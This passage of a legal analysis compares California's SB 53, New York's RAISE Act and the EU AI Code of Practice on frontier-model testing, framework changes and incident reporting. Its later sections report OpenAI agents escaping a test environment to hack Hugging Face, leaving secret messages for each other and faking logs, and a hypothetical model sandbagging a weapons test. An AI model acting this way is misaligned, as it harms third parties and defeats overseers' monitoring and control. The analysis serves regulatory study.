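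Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, both thought the models in the attack appeared to meet the definition. Johnston also thought this could be disputed, because the flaws the models exploited might not count as "all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions on this point and referred to an ongoing review.

The passage that Nolan quoted requires a halt until OpenAI has "specified" standards for safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical level. Read literally, the company could resume development once it had written the standards, even if it had not yet met them. Calvin interpreted the framework more strictly, as requiring OpenAI to implement safeguards before development can continue.

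The Preparedness Framework was a voluntary commitment, as the article calls it, when OpenAI first adopted it, but since January 2026 SB 53 has obliged large developers to comply with their frameworks. If the Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's framework under the act, failing to halt when the pledge required it would violate the act. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. That may be right about the attack itself, since the law's categories of reportable incident are narrow, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI complied with its framework, a separate duty that applies even without a reportable incident.

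### Changing the framework

A developer that doesn't want to keep a commitment can try to remove it from its framework. Under SB 53 and RAISE, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't have to get permission or give advance notice, and neither statute prevents it from weakening a commitment.

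In the example, the early test gives the company time to amend its framework. Suppose the framework promises a pause once a fuller test confirms that a model has passed the threshold. On day 21, the day after the automated result, management deletes the promise. When the fuller test confirms the result on day 45, the amended framework no longer requires a pause. The company has until day 51 to publish the change, so for six days after the confirmed result, the public version could still contain a promise that the company regards as void.

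The Attorney General could object that the deletion has no effect until publication. The statutes require the developer to comply with the framework it publishes, which suggests that the old version binds it until then. The company would answer that the 30 days run from the modification, so the modification must exist before publication. The text doesn't resolve this, but a company that plans ahead could avoid the argument by publishing the new version on day 21. If it waited until after day 45, it would already have been in breach for any time it trained under the old promise, and nothing in the statutes suggests that a later amendment excuses an earlier breach.

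A company can also reinterpret its framework without rewording it. In a note in one model's system card, OpenAI explained what its framework was meant to require and left the rewording for later. The note modified nothing if it only restated the existing rule, but if it removed a safeguard that the framework had required, it looks like a material modification, and the law requires the company to publish a new version and justify the change. The statutes don't define "material", so a company can describe a change as a clarification and leave the state to prove otherwise.

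The Code is stricter about records. Signatories must log each update in a changelog that gives the version number, the date, what changed and why. They must send the AI Office the unredacted updated framework within five business days of confirming it. The framework must also remain at least state of the art, which gives the Commission a ground for challenging a weaker version. But the public may learn less than in the United States, because the Code requires signatories to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

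### Whether disclosure restrains developers

One objection is that a legal duty does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it. Johnston made a version of this point about SB 53 when he told Nolan "how low the floor" was. A company could choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, so long as it did not violate the plan or lie about it.

The usual defence is that a company must loosen its promises publicly and explain itself truthfully. Both state laws prohibit a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about how it implements or complies with its framework. The example developer would break these rules if it announced on day 46 that none of its models had passed a danger threshold, or if it claimed to follow its framework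 while training through a promised pause.

The rule also applies to the justification the law requires for an amendment. Suppose the company deletes its promise to pause because it fears losing customers, but writes that new research has made the pause unnecessary. That would be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. If it wrote instead that its competitors were not pausing and it did not want to fall behind, the statement would be true and the amendment would be valid, even if the justification was poor.

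The ban is also limited to statements, so a company that says nothing about the day-20 result hasn't broken it, unless the silence makes something else it has said misleading. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt, which could protect OpenAI's claim to have complied with SB 53 even if a court later rejected its reading of the framework. The exemption covers only statements, so it would not excuse the breach itself. Companies may also redact published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they have removed and why, but outsiders can't easily check a redacted threshold or mitigation.

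A state can also pursue misleading safety claims under older laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during testing while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The caption does not cite SB 53, but it does cite the unfair competition law, which also covers unlawful business practices and so lets the state pursue violations of other statutes. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

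Publicity brings criticism, but a company can choose to tolerate it. When Anthropic weakened its commitments to pause in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the Future of Life Institute called on the company to reverse the change, but the weaker version was already in place. Disclosure is likely to have more influence on a company that cares about its reputation and has time to reconsider than on one in the middle of an expensive training run. On day 21, the example developer could withdraw its promise to pause, publish an honest explanation, and keep training without breaching the framework duty in either state law.

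## Duties to assess a model before release

The company's lawyers' first question on day 20 was whether the developer must run the fuller test, and by when. SB 53 and RAISE do not prescribe a test at any point in training. The EU Code requires testing during training but lets each signatory choose the dates. The Code's only fixed deadline for a new model is to complete a full assessment before release on the EU market.

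### Trigger points in the Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025) requires signatories to assess systemic risk "continuously" throughout the model lifecycle (Measure 1.2). During training, they do this mainly through "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests.

A signatory runs these tests at trigger points it sets in advance. It can define them by time, training compute or stage of development. It can also tie them to a change in who uses the model, what tools the model has, or how much computing power it gets when answering. The framework must describe and justify the trigger points. The Code sets no minimum number of trigger points and no maximum gap between them.

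If the example developer's framework provides for an automated test every 20 days, the company has committed to testing on days 20, 40, 60 and 80. If the framework instead has a single trigger point at the end of pre-training, the developer could train for 87 days without testing. It would then discover the weapons ability in a model trained with more than four times the compute of the day-20 checkpoint.

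The framework with one trigger point would be hard to defend. Trigger points must be "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and a single test at the end of a three-month run is hard to describe as continuous assessment. But the AI Office would have to rely on general wording, because the Code sets no numerical requirement that the company has failed to meet.

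A company new to the Code might also begin training before it has set any trigger points. It might not confirm its framework until day 12, or even day 45, on the earlier timetable. A company that already sells a covered model should have a framework in place.

### From an early warning to a full assessment

Under Measure 1.2, a signatory must respond to worrying results by widening or deepening its assessment, or by carrying out a full one. After the day-20 result, the example developer could therefore run a broader set of biology tests instead of a full assessment. It could hardly justify doing nothing, since the result passed the company's own threshold. The Code sets no deadline for the follow-up.

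The full process has four steps. First, the signatory identifies the systemic risks that the model poses. It must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A developer that starts a full assessment because of the biology alert must therefore also examine the other three risks. The signatory also writes scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm.

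The signatory then analyses each risk. It gathers evidence from outside the model, such as published research and expert interviews, and runs evaluations on the model itself. It then maps how harm could occur and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

The signatory then decides whether the risks are acceptable by comparing them with its tiers and adding a safety margin. The margin must allow for capabilities that the tests missed, safeguards that people may get around, and improvements in capability after the assessment. The last of these matters a great deal for a model still in training.

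If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the process from the beginning. A separate measure governs whether the signatory may continue developing the model in the meantime.

The signatory must complete this process before it places the model on the market, and again whenever it has to update its Model Report, the document on risks and safeguards that it gives the AI Office by release. A new model has no Model Report to update before launch, so the fixed deadline is the launch. If the example developer launches on day 147, 60 days after training ends, that deadline falls 102 days after the fuller test confirmed the result.

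The update rule can apply earlier when a company retrains a model that is already on sale. Further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities is one of the listed grounds for an update. The company must finish the full assessment before selling the changed version.

A signatory doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. The example developer could reuse some of its day-45 work before launch, but the finished model will have been trained with nearly twice the compute of the checkpoint it tested, so a finding that the checkpoint could not do something would be weak evidence that the finished model can't.

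### Standards for a full evaluation

Appendix 3 of the Code sets standards for the evaluations in a full assessment. Lighter tests are exempt, so the day-20 test can be fairly crude.

A full evaluation must have internal validity, meaning that its results are accurate in the test setting. Testers can support this by using large enough samples and keeping the test questions out of the training data. The evaluation must also have external validity, meaning that its results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test setting. Other researchers must be able to reproduce the results with the same materials.

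The testers must also make a serious effort to draw out the model's full ability, which the Code calls elicitation. They must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and give it the tools it would have in its expected use. They must reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms, known as sandbagging. They may have to fine-tune a raw checkpoint before they can trust a low score. If the company relies on safeguards to make a risk acceptable, the testers must test those safeguards, including against people trying to defeat them.

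Under the Code, members of the testing team might qualify through a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. The team needs adequate computing power, staff and time, as well as access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

Twenty business days is four weeks, so a full evaluation that begins on day 20 would end on about day 48. The example developer's fuller test finishes three days sooner. The earlier finish would not in itself breach the Code, which gives twenty business days as an example of adequate time. Training continues during the evaluation, and by day 48 the newest checkpoint has about 2.4 times the compute of the day-20 checkpoint.

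The company must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, another model the company can treat as a safe reference. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. If the example checkpoint is the company's first model past the biological weapons threshold, this exception would not cover that risk.

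The other exception covers a company that can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. If the developer opened a call on day 45 and then allowed another 20 business days for testing, it would have outside results on about day 101, two weeks after the end of training. Opening the call on day 20 would move the results up to about day 76. Giving evaluators this early access would not count as deployment under the state laws.

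### No prescribed test in California or New York

SB 53 and RAISE contain no equivalent of trigger points or Appendix 3. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, explains that the bill sets no particular standards for a developer's disclosures. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Amendments shortly before the final votes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

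A developer must follow its own framework, which can still create a duty to test during training. If the framework requires a full biology evaluation within 30 days of an automated alert, the example developer must finish one by day 50 if the law covers the checkpoint on day 20, which is disputed. If the framework requires evaluation only before deployment, the developer can wait until just before launch.

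The framework must also describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Neither statute requires the company to hire any. A company that rarely uses outside evaluators could probably comply by saying so, although RAISE would require it to explain this in detail.

### The meaning of "extensively internally"

Both state laws require the framework to cover how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Extensive internal use can begin before release, but neither law defines the phrase. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) ask whether it refers to how long or how much staff use the model, how deeply the company builds it into its systems, or how far the company relies on its output.

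These measures can lead to different conclusions. Suppose 2,000 employees of the example developer ask the checkpoint occasional coding questions, and none of them lets it change anything on its own. At another company, three engineers run thousands of copies of a model around the clock and let the copies edit the code that trains its successor. Use is more extensive at the first company by headcount, but at the second by volume and access to important systems.

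In ordinary English, "extensively" suggests quantity. The provision's purpose suggests that access and autonomy count too, since both statutes address models that get around their developers' oversight. A developer could define the term in its own framework, and an attorney general who thought the definition too narrow would have to persuade a court that the framework did not comply. New York could settle the definition more easily, because its AI office could define the phrase by rule.

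The word "decision" is also hard to apply. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can move gradually from experiments to everyday work without a clear moment of deployment. The example developer's staff may have started with a few trials and come to depend on the checkpoint before anyone in management considered whether to deploy it.

Some obligations for internal use apply even when that use is not extensive. Kwon and Casper treat extensive use as the threshold at which these obligations begin, which overstates the gap in coverage. Only the provision on reviewing deployment decisions mentions extensive use. A separate provision requires the framework to cover how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from any internal use. The developer must also send the state summaries of its internal-use assessments, whether or not the use is extensive.

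### Transparency reports at deployment

The state laws require a developer to report publicly on a model's risks only when it deploys the model. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer's report must cover basic matters such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Developers can include all this in the system card that many companies already publish with a new model.

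The example developer owes no transparency report on day 20 or day 45. If it gives a business customer early access on day 100, the report is due then, even if the public launch is weeks away. If only its own staff ever use the model, the report is never due.

Even at launch, the report may not mention the early result. California law requires the report to summarize assessments conducted "pursuant to" the developer's framework. If the framework provides only for tests of the finished model, the company could argue that the day-20 test was an informal check outside it. But the ban on misleading statements would prevent the company from writing, for example, that testing throughout development had raised no concerns.

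### Confidential summaries of internal-use risk

Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models, by default every three months.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made internal-use assessments public, but legislators made the filings confidential in the September 2025 amendments. Business groups still objected. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's analysis, the state chamber of commerce and two technology associations said filing every three months was unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the filings. The final act requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The public may therefore never see an official account of the risks of a model that stays inside the company.

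California's SB 53 allows "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer", which the company only has to communicate in writing. The New York State Legislature changed "specified" to "requested" and added that the state's AI office must agree, so New York can refuse an unreasonable schedule at the outset, while California could challenge it in court.

The delay after day 45 depends on when the developer last filed a summary. If one is due that day, the state could find out immediately. The table shows the longest delay, which occurs if the developer filed its last summary on day 44.

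| Interval between summaries | Next summary due | Delay after day 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | About day 135 | About 90 days |
| Six months | About day 226 | About 181 days |
| One year | About day 409 | About 364 days |

Even on the default three-month schedule, the state could receive the summary 48 days after training ends. On a six-month schedule, a developer that launched the model on day 147 would tell the public about its risks in the transparency report before sending the state the confidential summary. In New York, the first summary will be due around the start of April 2027 if the three months run from the day RAISE takes effect.

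### Whether the summary must include the test

These delays apply only if the test result belongs in the summary. The duty covers "any assessment", which most naturally means every assessment the developer makes, but it doesn't expressly require the developer to make one. A company that never assessed the risk from internal use would have nothing to summarise, though it would probably be in breach of its framework, which must cover how it assesses that risk.

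The duty probably does not cover tests of a checkpoint that nobody uses. The statutory definition of catastrophic risk lists storage and use separately, and the summaries cover only risk from internal "use". On this reading, theft of an idle checkpoint is a storage risk, and the developer need not send the state an assessment of it.

The opposing argument is that testing a model is a way of using it. The Hugging Face attack supports this argument to some extent, because the models involved escaped during testing. But a written biology exam with no tools or internet access creates little risk of that kind, and its purpose is to learn what the model could do if someone used it.

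Staff in the example use a checkpoint, but that may not make the day-45 test an assessment of internal-use risk. They may be using an earlier copy than the one being tested. Also, a biology test score measures capability, and it becomes an assessment of internal-use risk only when someone considers what employees could do with the model or what the model might do itself. The day-45 test would count if the team asked whether a malicious employee could use the checkpoint to make a weapon. If the team only recorded a score, the company could argue that it had nothing to report. A developer could exploit this by keeping its capability tests separate from any discussion of who has access.

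### Proposals for earlier reports

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the rules on internal use: uncertain scope, assessments at fixed points for systems that keep changing, and regulators' dependence on what companies tell them. In their example of the timing problem, a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the model's abilities may be very different, although the company considered each change too small to report. The quarterly summary may then describe the model only as it was at one point in time.

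Under the Code, both changes to the model and the passage of time can trigger duties, but Kwon and Casper find a similar weakness in the rules on changes, because the provider judges whether a change is material. They discuss several remedies without choosing between them. Regulators could require new assessments when a model shows certain capabilities or takes on certain tasks, or could require continuous logs that an inspector can audit. They warn that companies might train models to pass the tests, and that regulators would need technical staff to interpret the logs.

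Internal use can begin and end between two quarterly filings. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally from February 24, 2026, and announced it six weeks later, on April 7. A six-week period that starts at a random point in a three-month filing cycle has a slightly better than even chance of containing no filing date. In that case, the state would learn of the internal use only after it had ended or the model had become public.

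Delaney and colleagues propose a faster timetable, tied to the developer's safety case, which is a structured argument that internal use of a model is acceptably safe. The case should cover both the model misbehaving on its own and employees misusing it. The developer would examine whether the model or the employees have the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. If a change seriously undermines the argument, the developer would send the regulator a full update within 14 days. It would also continue to report quarterly, in case many small changes added up to a large one.

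Under this proposal, if the day-45 result undermined the safety case, the example developer would have to report by day 59. Because the result concerns what a malicious employee could do with the model, the developer would have to explain why its access controls and monitoring still made internal use safe. It could argue that the checkpoint adds little to the risk from AI systems already available to the public, but that would be difficult if none of them gave comparable help with weapons.

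The guide describes all three regimes as requiring reports on safeguards and remaining risks from internal use, but the state laws expressly require only summaries of assessments. By its own account, the guide goes beyond the legal minimum in several respects, and the state laws leave developers considerable discretion over what the reports contain.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, concentrate on those contents. They group the information under capabilities, use, safeguards and governance, and pick out four items as especially useful and not too burdensome:

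- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones
- what safeguards apply to internal models
- what worrying behaviour the company monitors for, and how it plans to respond
- what share of changes to the training process for its leading models a human expert reviews, and how

For the example developer, the comparison with public models would reveal the most. If the developer answered honestly, the state would learn that the checkpoint had a weapons capability the company's released models lacked, whether or not anyone had written a formal assessment of internal use.

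Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They acknowledge that a fixed schedule is easier to enforce, and that reports triggered by changes depend on companies monitoring themselves and may encourage them to rush. A regulator would also struggle to check the reports without access to the models. They cite one recent attempt to provide such access, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluation organisation METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk report.

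### Developer discretion and fixed test points

Anthropic argued for discretion when it supported SB 53. In a letter quoted by the California Legislature, the company praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, a broader California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Testing methods change quickly, so a test written into a statute could soon be too easy to tell dangerous models from safe ones. Developers also know their own training runs. A date fixed by law might require them to test a checkpoint that follows instructions too poorly for the result to mean much, and the test would still take up staff time and chips.

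The main argument for fixed test points is that developers with discretion over testing can benefit from not knowing what their models can do. Under the state laws, a developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to apply safeguards under its framework, summarise the finding for the state and describe it at launch, whereas a developer that doesn't test has nothing to act on or report. A compulsory test would remove much of that advantage. Charnock and colleagues mention a related concern, that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely.

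Anthropic's argument is mostly about how to test, and a law could set the timing while leaving the method to the developer. It might require a dangerous-capability test when a model passes 10^26 operations and after each further 10^26. In the example, those tests would fall on about days 29, 58 and 87. An inspector could use the company's computing records to check whether each test happened on time. Kwon and Casper point out that mechanical thresholds are easy to verify but may not track risk. A compute schedule would miss a model that became dangerous through a small amount of fine-tuning or new tools, so the developer would still need to test after such changes.

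The quality of the tests would remain a problem. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview for signs of misalignment before it allowed wide internal use. This shows that a company can test a model first without much delay. But the Code suggests 20 business days for a full evaluation, and a law that specified only when testing must happen would allow either length.

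## Duties to tell the authorities

Neither the state laws nor the EU rules require a developer to tell an authority that a model in training has crossed a capability threshold. The duties with short deadlines apply to incidents, and most types of incident the statutes list involve harm that has already happened. On day 45 the example developer has a confirmed test result but no incident, so it does not have to file an urgent report with any authority.

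### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 and RAISE require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature listed four kinds, and New York copied the list:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
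- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if two further conditions are met

If thieves copied the example checkpoint on day 50, they would have a model that can help make a biological weapon, but the developer would owe neither state an incident report unless the theft resulted in death or injury. California's whistleblower provisions define the same kind of incident more broadly, to include theft that results in property damage or loss. The legislature evidently considered property losses and left them out of the reporting duty.

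The second kind depends on what it means for a catastrophic risk to materialise. The natural reading is that harm must reach the scale in the statutory definition, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, takes this reading. A looser reading would cover any harm from the listed types of conduct, such as a small cyberattack that a model carries out without human oversight. SB 53 is to be construed liberally, which gives the looser reading some support, but that reading would make the casualty and damage figures largely redundant.

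Only the deception category can apply when no one has been harmed. The model must deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It must do so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The exclusion for evaluations lets a developer study deception without reporting every instance of it in the study. But "this behavior" refers to deception, so the exclusion doesn't cover tests of other abilities. If the example checkpoint deliberately gave wrong answers in a biology test to hide its ability, the developer might have to report it, depending on whether the test counted as monitoring and whether the deception showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. This is an odd result, because a developer may have to report a model for hiding its weapons ability but doesn't have to report one for displaying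 it openly.

### What the legislatures said reporting was for

The California Legislature gave incident reporting a wider purpose than this list suggests. It found that timely reports help officials "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when a frontier model develops advanced capabilities that may threaten the public, a description that fits day 45 well. The New York State Legislature adopted most of the sentence but shortened the quoted phrase to "monitor effectively".

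Findings can help a court choose between two plausible readings of an operative section, but they can't add a fifth kind of incident to a closed list. Another of California's findings connects incident reporting with "post-deployment impacts", which suggests that legislators were thinking of harm in the outside world. But they expected some incidents to occur before release, since the reporting form must include whether an incident was associated with internal use.

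According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill, as amended in the Assembly, required developers to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols and transparency reports and to disclose when their models exceeded them. The enacted law does not expressly require developers to disclose a crossing, only to provide the summary of assessments and results due at deployment. If the Attorney General argued that a crossing was reportable on day 45, the company could respond that legislators had considered requiring disclosure of crossings but enacted a weaker rule.

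### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
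- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This is a much lower bar than California's, since one death or one case of serious property damage is enough. But it still requires such an outcome, and a test score on day 45 has not led to one.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* appears to go further than the Act on cybersecurity. Measure 9.3 sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks and the removal of model weights by an intruder or by the model itself. The Act's definition of "serious incident", in Article 3(49), does not mention such breaches, and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions take priority. A company could therefore argue that it need not report a breach until the breach causes one of the harms listed there. The AI Office could answer that stolen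 weights are valuable property, and that signatories are to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk. If the Office is right, the example developer would have to report the day-50 theft by day 55, even though neither state would require a report.

The Code also covers "near misses", where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories don't have to report a near miss on its own, but they may have to include data on near misses in a later report on a related serious incident. A near miss can also be a reason to review the framework. The day-45 result is probably not even a near miss, because nobody was close to using the model for a weapon.

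### Reporting deadlines

| Rule | What has happened | Deadline | When the period starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that it has |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the danger |
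| Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Same |

California's reporting period starts on "discovering the critical safety incident", which leaves room for delay when the facts are clear but their legal status is not. A company might know that a model had falsified a log and still claim that it discovered no incident until its lawyers had decided whether the risk had materially increased. New York's wording makes such a delay harder to justify, because the 72 hours can start when the company learns the facts. Under the Code, a signatory must report even if it only suspects, "with reasonable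 likelihood", that its model caused the harm.

An imminent danger triggers the 24-hour rule only if it comes from a critical safety incident. If the example developer learned on day 45 that an employee was about to use the checkpoint to make a pathogen, neither statute's 24-hour rule would clearly apply, because no one had been hurt yet and the model had not deceived anyone. The company would still have strong reason to call the police.

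Suppose that, in the same example, staff also discover on day 45 that the checkpoint has been falsifying records of its coding work to avoid monitoring, and that this meets every condition for the deception category. The New York report would be due on day 48 and the California report on day 60. The weapons result might help to show that catastrophic risk had increased, but the statutes require the manner of the deception to demonstrate the increase, so the company could argue that the weapons result was irrelevant.

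The contents of the reports also differ. The states' forms must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A signatory's first report to the AI Office must also cover the resulting harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. The signatory must update the report at least every four weeks while the case is unresolved, and send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it.

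### Code notices that could reveal a crossing

The AI Office might learn of the day-45 result indirectly, through documents the developer has to update for other reasons, most likely its framework. Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must reassess its framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include a model whose capabilities have materially changed. If the reassessment leads to an update, the signatory must make it without undue delay and then send it to the AI Office within the usual five business days.

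If the example developer took two weeks to reassess and confirm the update, the AI Office would have the new version by about day 66. In the changelog, the developer could disclose that a model in training had reached the biological weapons tier. If it wrote only that it had added a higher tier in response to "recent progress in capabilities", the Office would have to ask what that meant.

Another possible source is the Model Report for a product already on sale. If the example developer sells an earlier model, that model's report must describe, at a high level, how more advanced models may differ in capabilities and behaviour, and what new safeguards the company plans for them. An update completed on day 60 should therefore give some idea of the new model's ability in biology, although a phrase as general as "stronger performance in the life sciences" might meet the requirement.

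Such an update may not be due when it would be useful. Signatories must update the report for their most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools have stayed the same since the last version. They must also update it when something materially undermines their case that the model's risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model. A test result for a different, unreleased model would not normally undermine that case.

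The company must file the new model's own report by the time the model goes on the EU market, day 147 in the example. It could deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, around day 168, if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The full report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, so the Office should learn of the day-45 test. If the company cancelled the EU launch, it would never have to file the report.

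### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get the answers to the test. According to Arnold and Llerena, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents were responsible.

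The deadlines depend on when OpenAI connected its agents with the breach. It may have done so by July 16 and did so no later than July 21, so the table gives the deadlines for both dates.

| Deadline | If OpenAI knew on July 16 | If OpenAI learned on July 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Both states, imminent danger (24 hours) | July 17 | July 22 |
| New York (72 hours) | July 19 | July 24 |
| California (15 days) | July 31 | August 5 |
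| Code, critical infrastructure (2 days) | July 18 | July 23 |
| Code, cybersecurity breach (5 days) | July 21 | July 26 |
| Code, death (10 days) | July 26 | July 31 |
| Code, other serious harm (15 days) | July 31 | August 5 |

The New York dates are hypothetical because RAISE was not yet in force. Nobody has reported a death, a physical danger or damage to critical infrastructure. The main deadlines are therefore California's 15 days and the Code's five days. The Code's 15-day deadline is also relevant if the attack seriously harmed property.

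#### California's view

The state maintains that no report was due. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office told the outlet that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

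Snow's conclusion is sound for the three categories that require harm, unless a court accepts the looser reading of "materialization". It is less certain for the deception category. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might meet some of that category's conditions but doubted that it met them all. They thought the exclusion for evaluations arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to elicit this kind of deception. They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

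Later evidence strengthens the case for deception. According to Mission Local, an independent report published in late August, after Snow had testified, found that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a log is plainly a deceptive technique against anyone who relies on it. The case would still depend on showing that the agents did this to subvert OpenAI's monitoring, and not merely to score better on the test.

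The dispute then depends on whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest condition to meet because the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. But the statutory definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control, and the agents did both. The condition concerns risk, so small actual losses don't settle whether it was met. Reasonable lawyers could disagree, and Snow's view looks less secure now than it did on August 10. California's 15-day period also runs from discovery, so if the falsified logs made the event an incident, the period would have started when OpenAI learned of them.

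The attack was apparently one of many escapes. California alleges in its November lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to having "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing", according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state says this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. SB 53 requires companies to report loss of control in itself only when it causes death or bodily injury. A company could therefore lose control of its agents 80 times without having to report any of the episodes to the state, provided no one was hurt and no episode met the conditions for deception.

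State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* cites a San Francisco Public Press account that SB 53 narrowed the earlier bill's requirement to report all incidents. The ITPro article also says SB 53 requires reports only in cases of physical harm, but that description omits the law's deception category.

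#### The European Commission's view

At the end of July, European Commission officials said that OpenAI had told them about the attack before making it public, and that Anthropic had done the same for its own models' break-ins at three other organisations, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official said that the companies would provide more information and that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

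Such a briefing may not satisfy the Code, which requires an initial report with specified contents. The Commission distinguishes between contact and a formal report. In the later RubyGems case, a spokesperson said OpenAI was in touch with the AI Office but had not submitted an official incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the duty applies.

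OpenAI did file a report on another episode. Between May and July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems turned a German wiki for software developers into a message board. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by these agents. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had sent an incident report, though he declined to say when. The harm seems smaller than that of a break-in at another company. It is hard to infer a consistent threshold from what OpenAI has reported, and a company may also file as a precaution without accepting that it has a duty to report.

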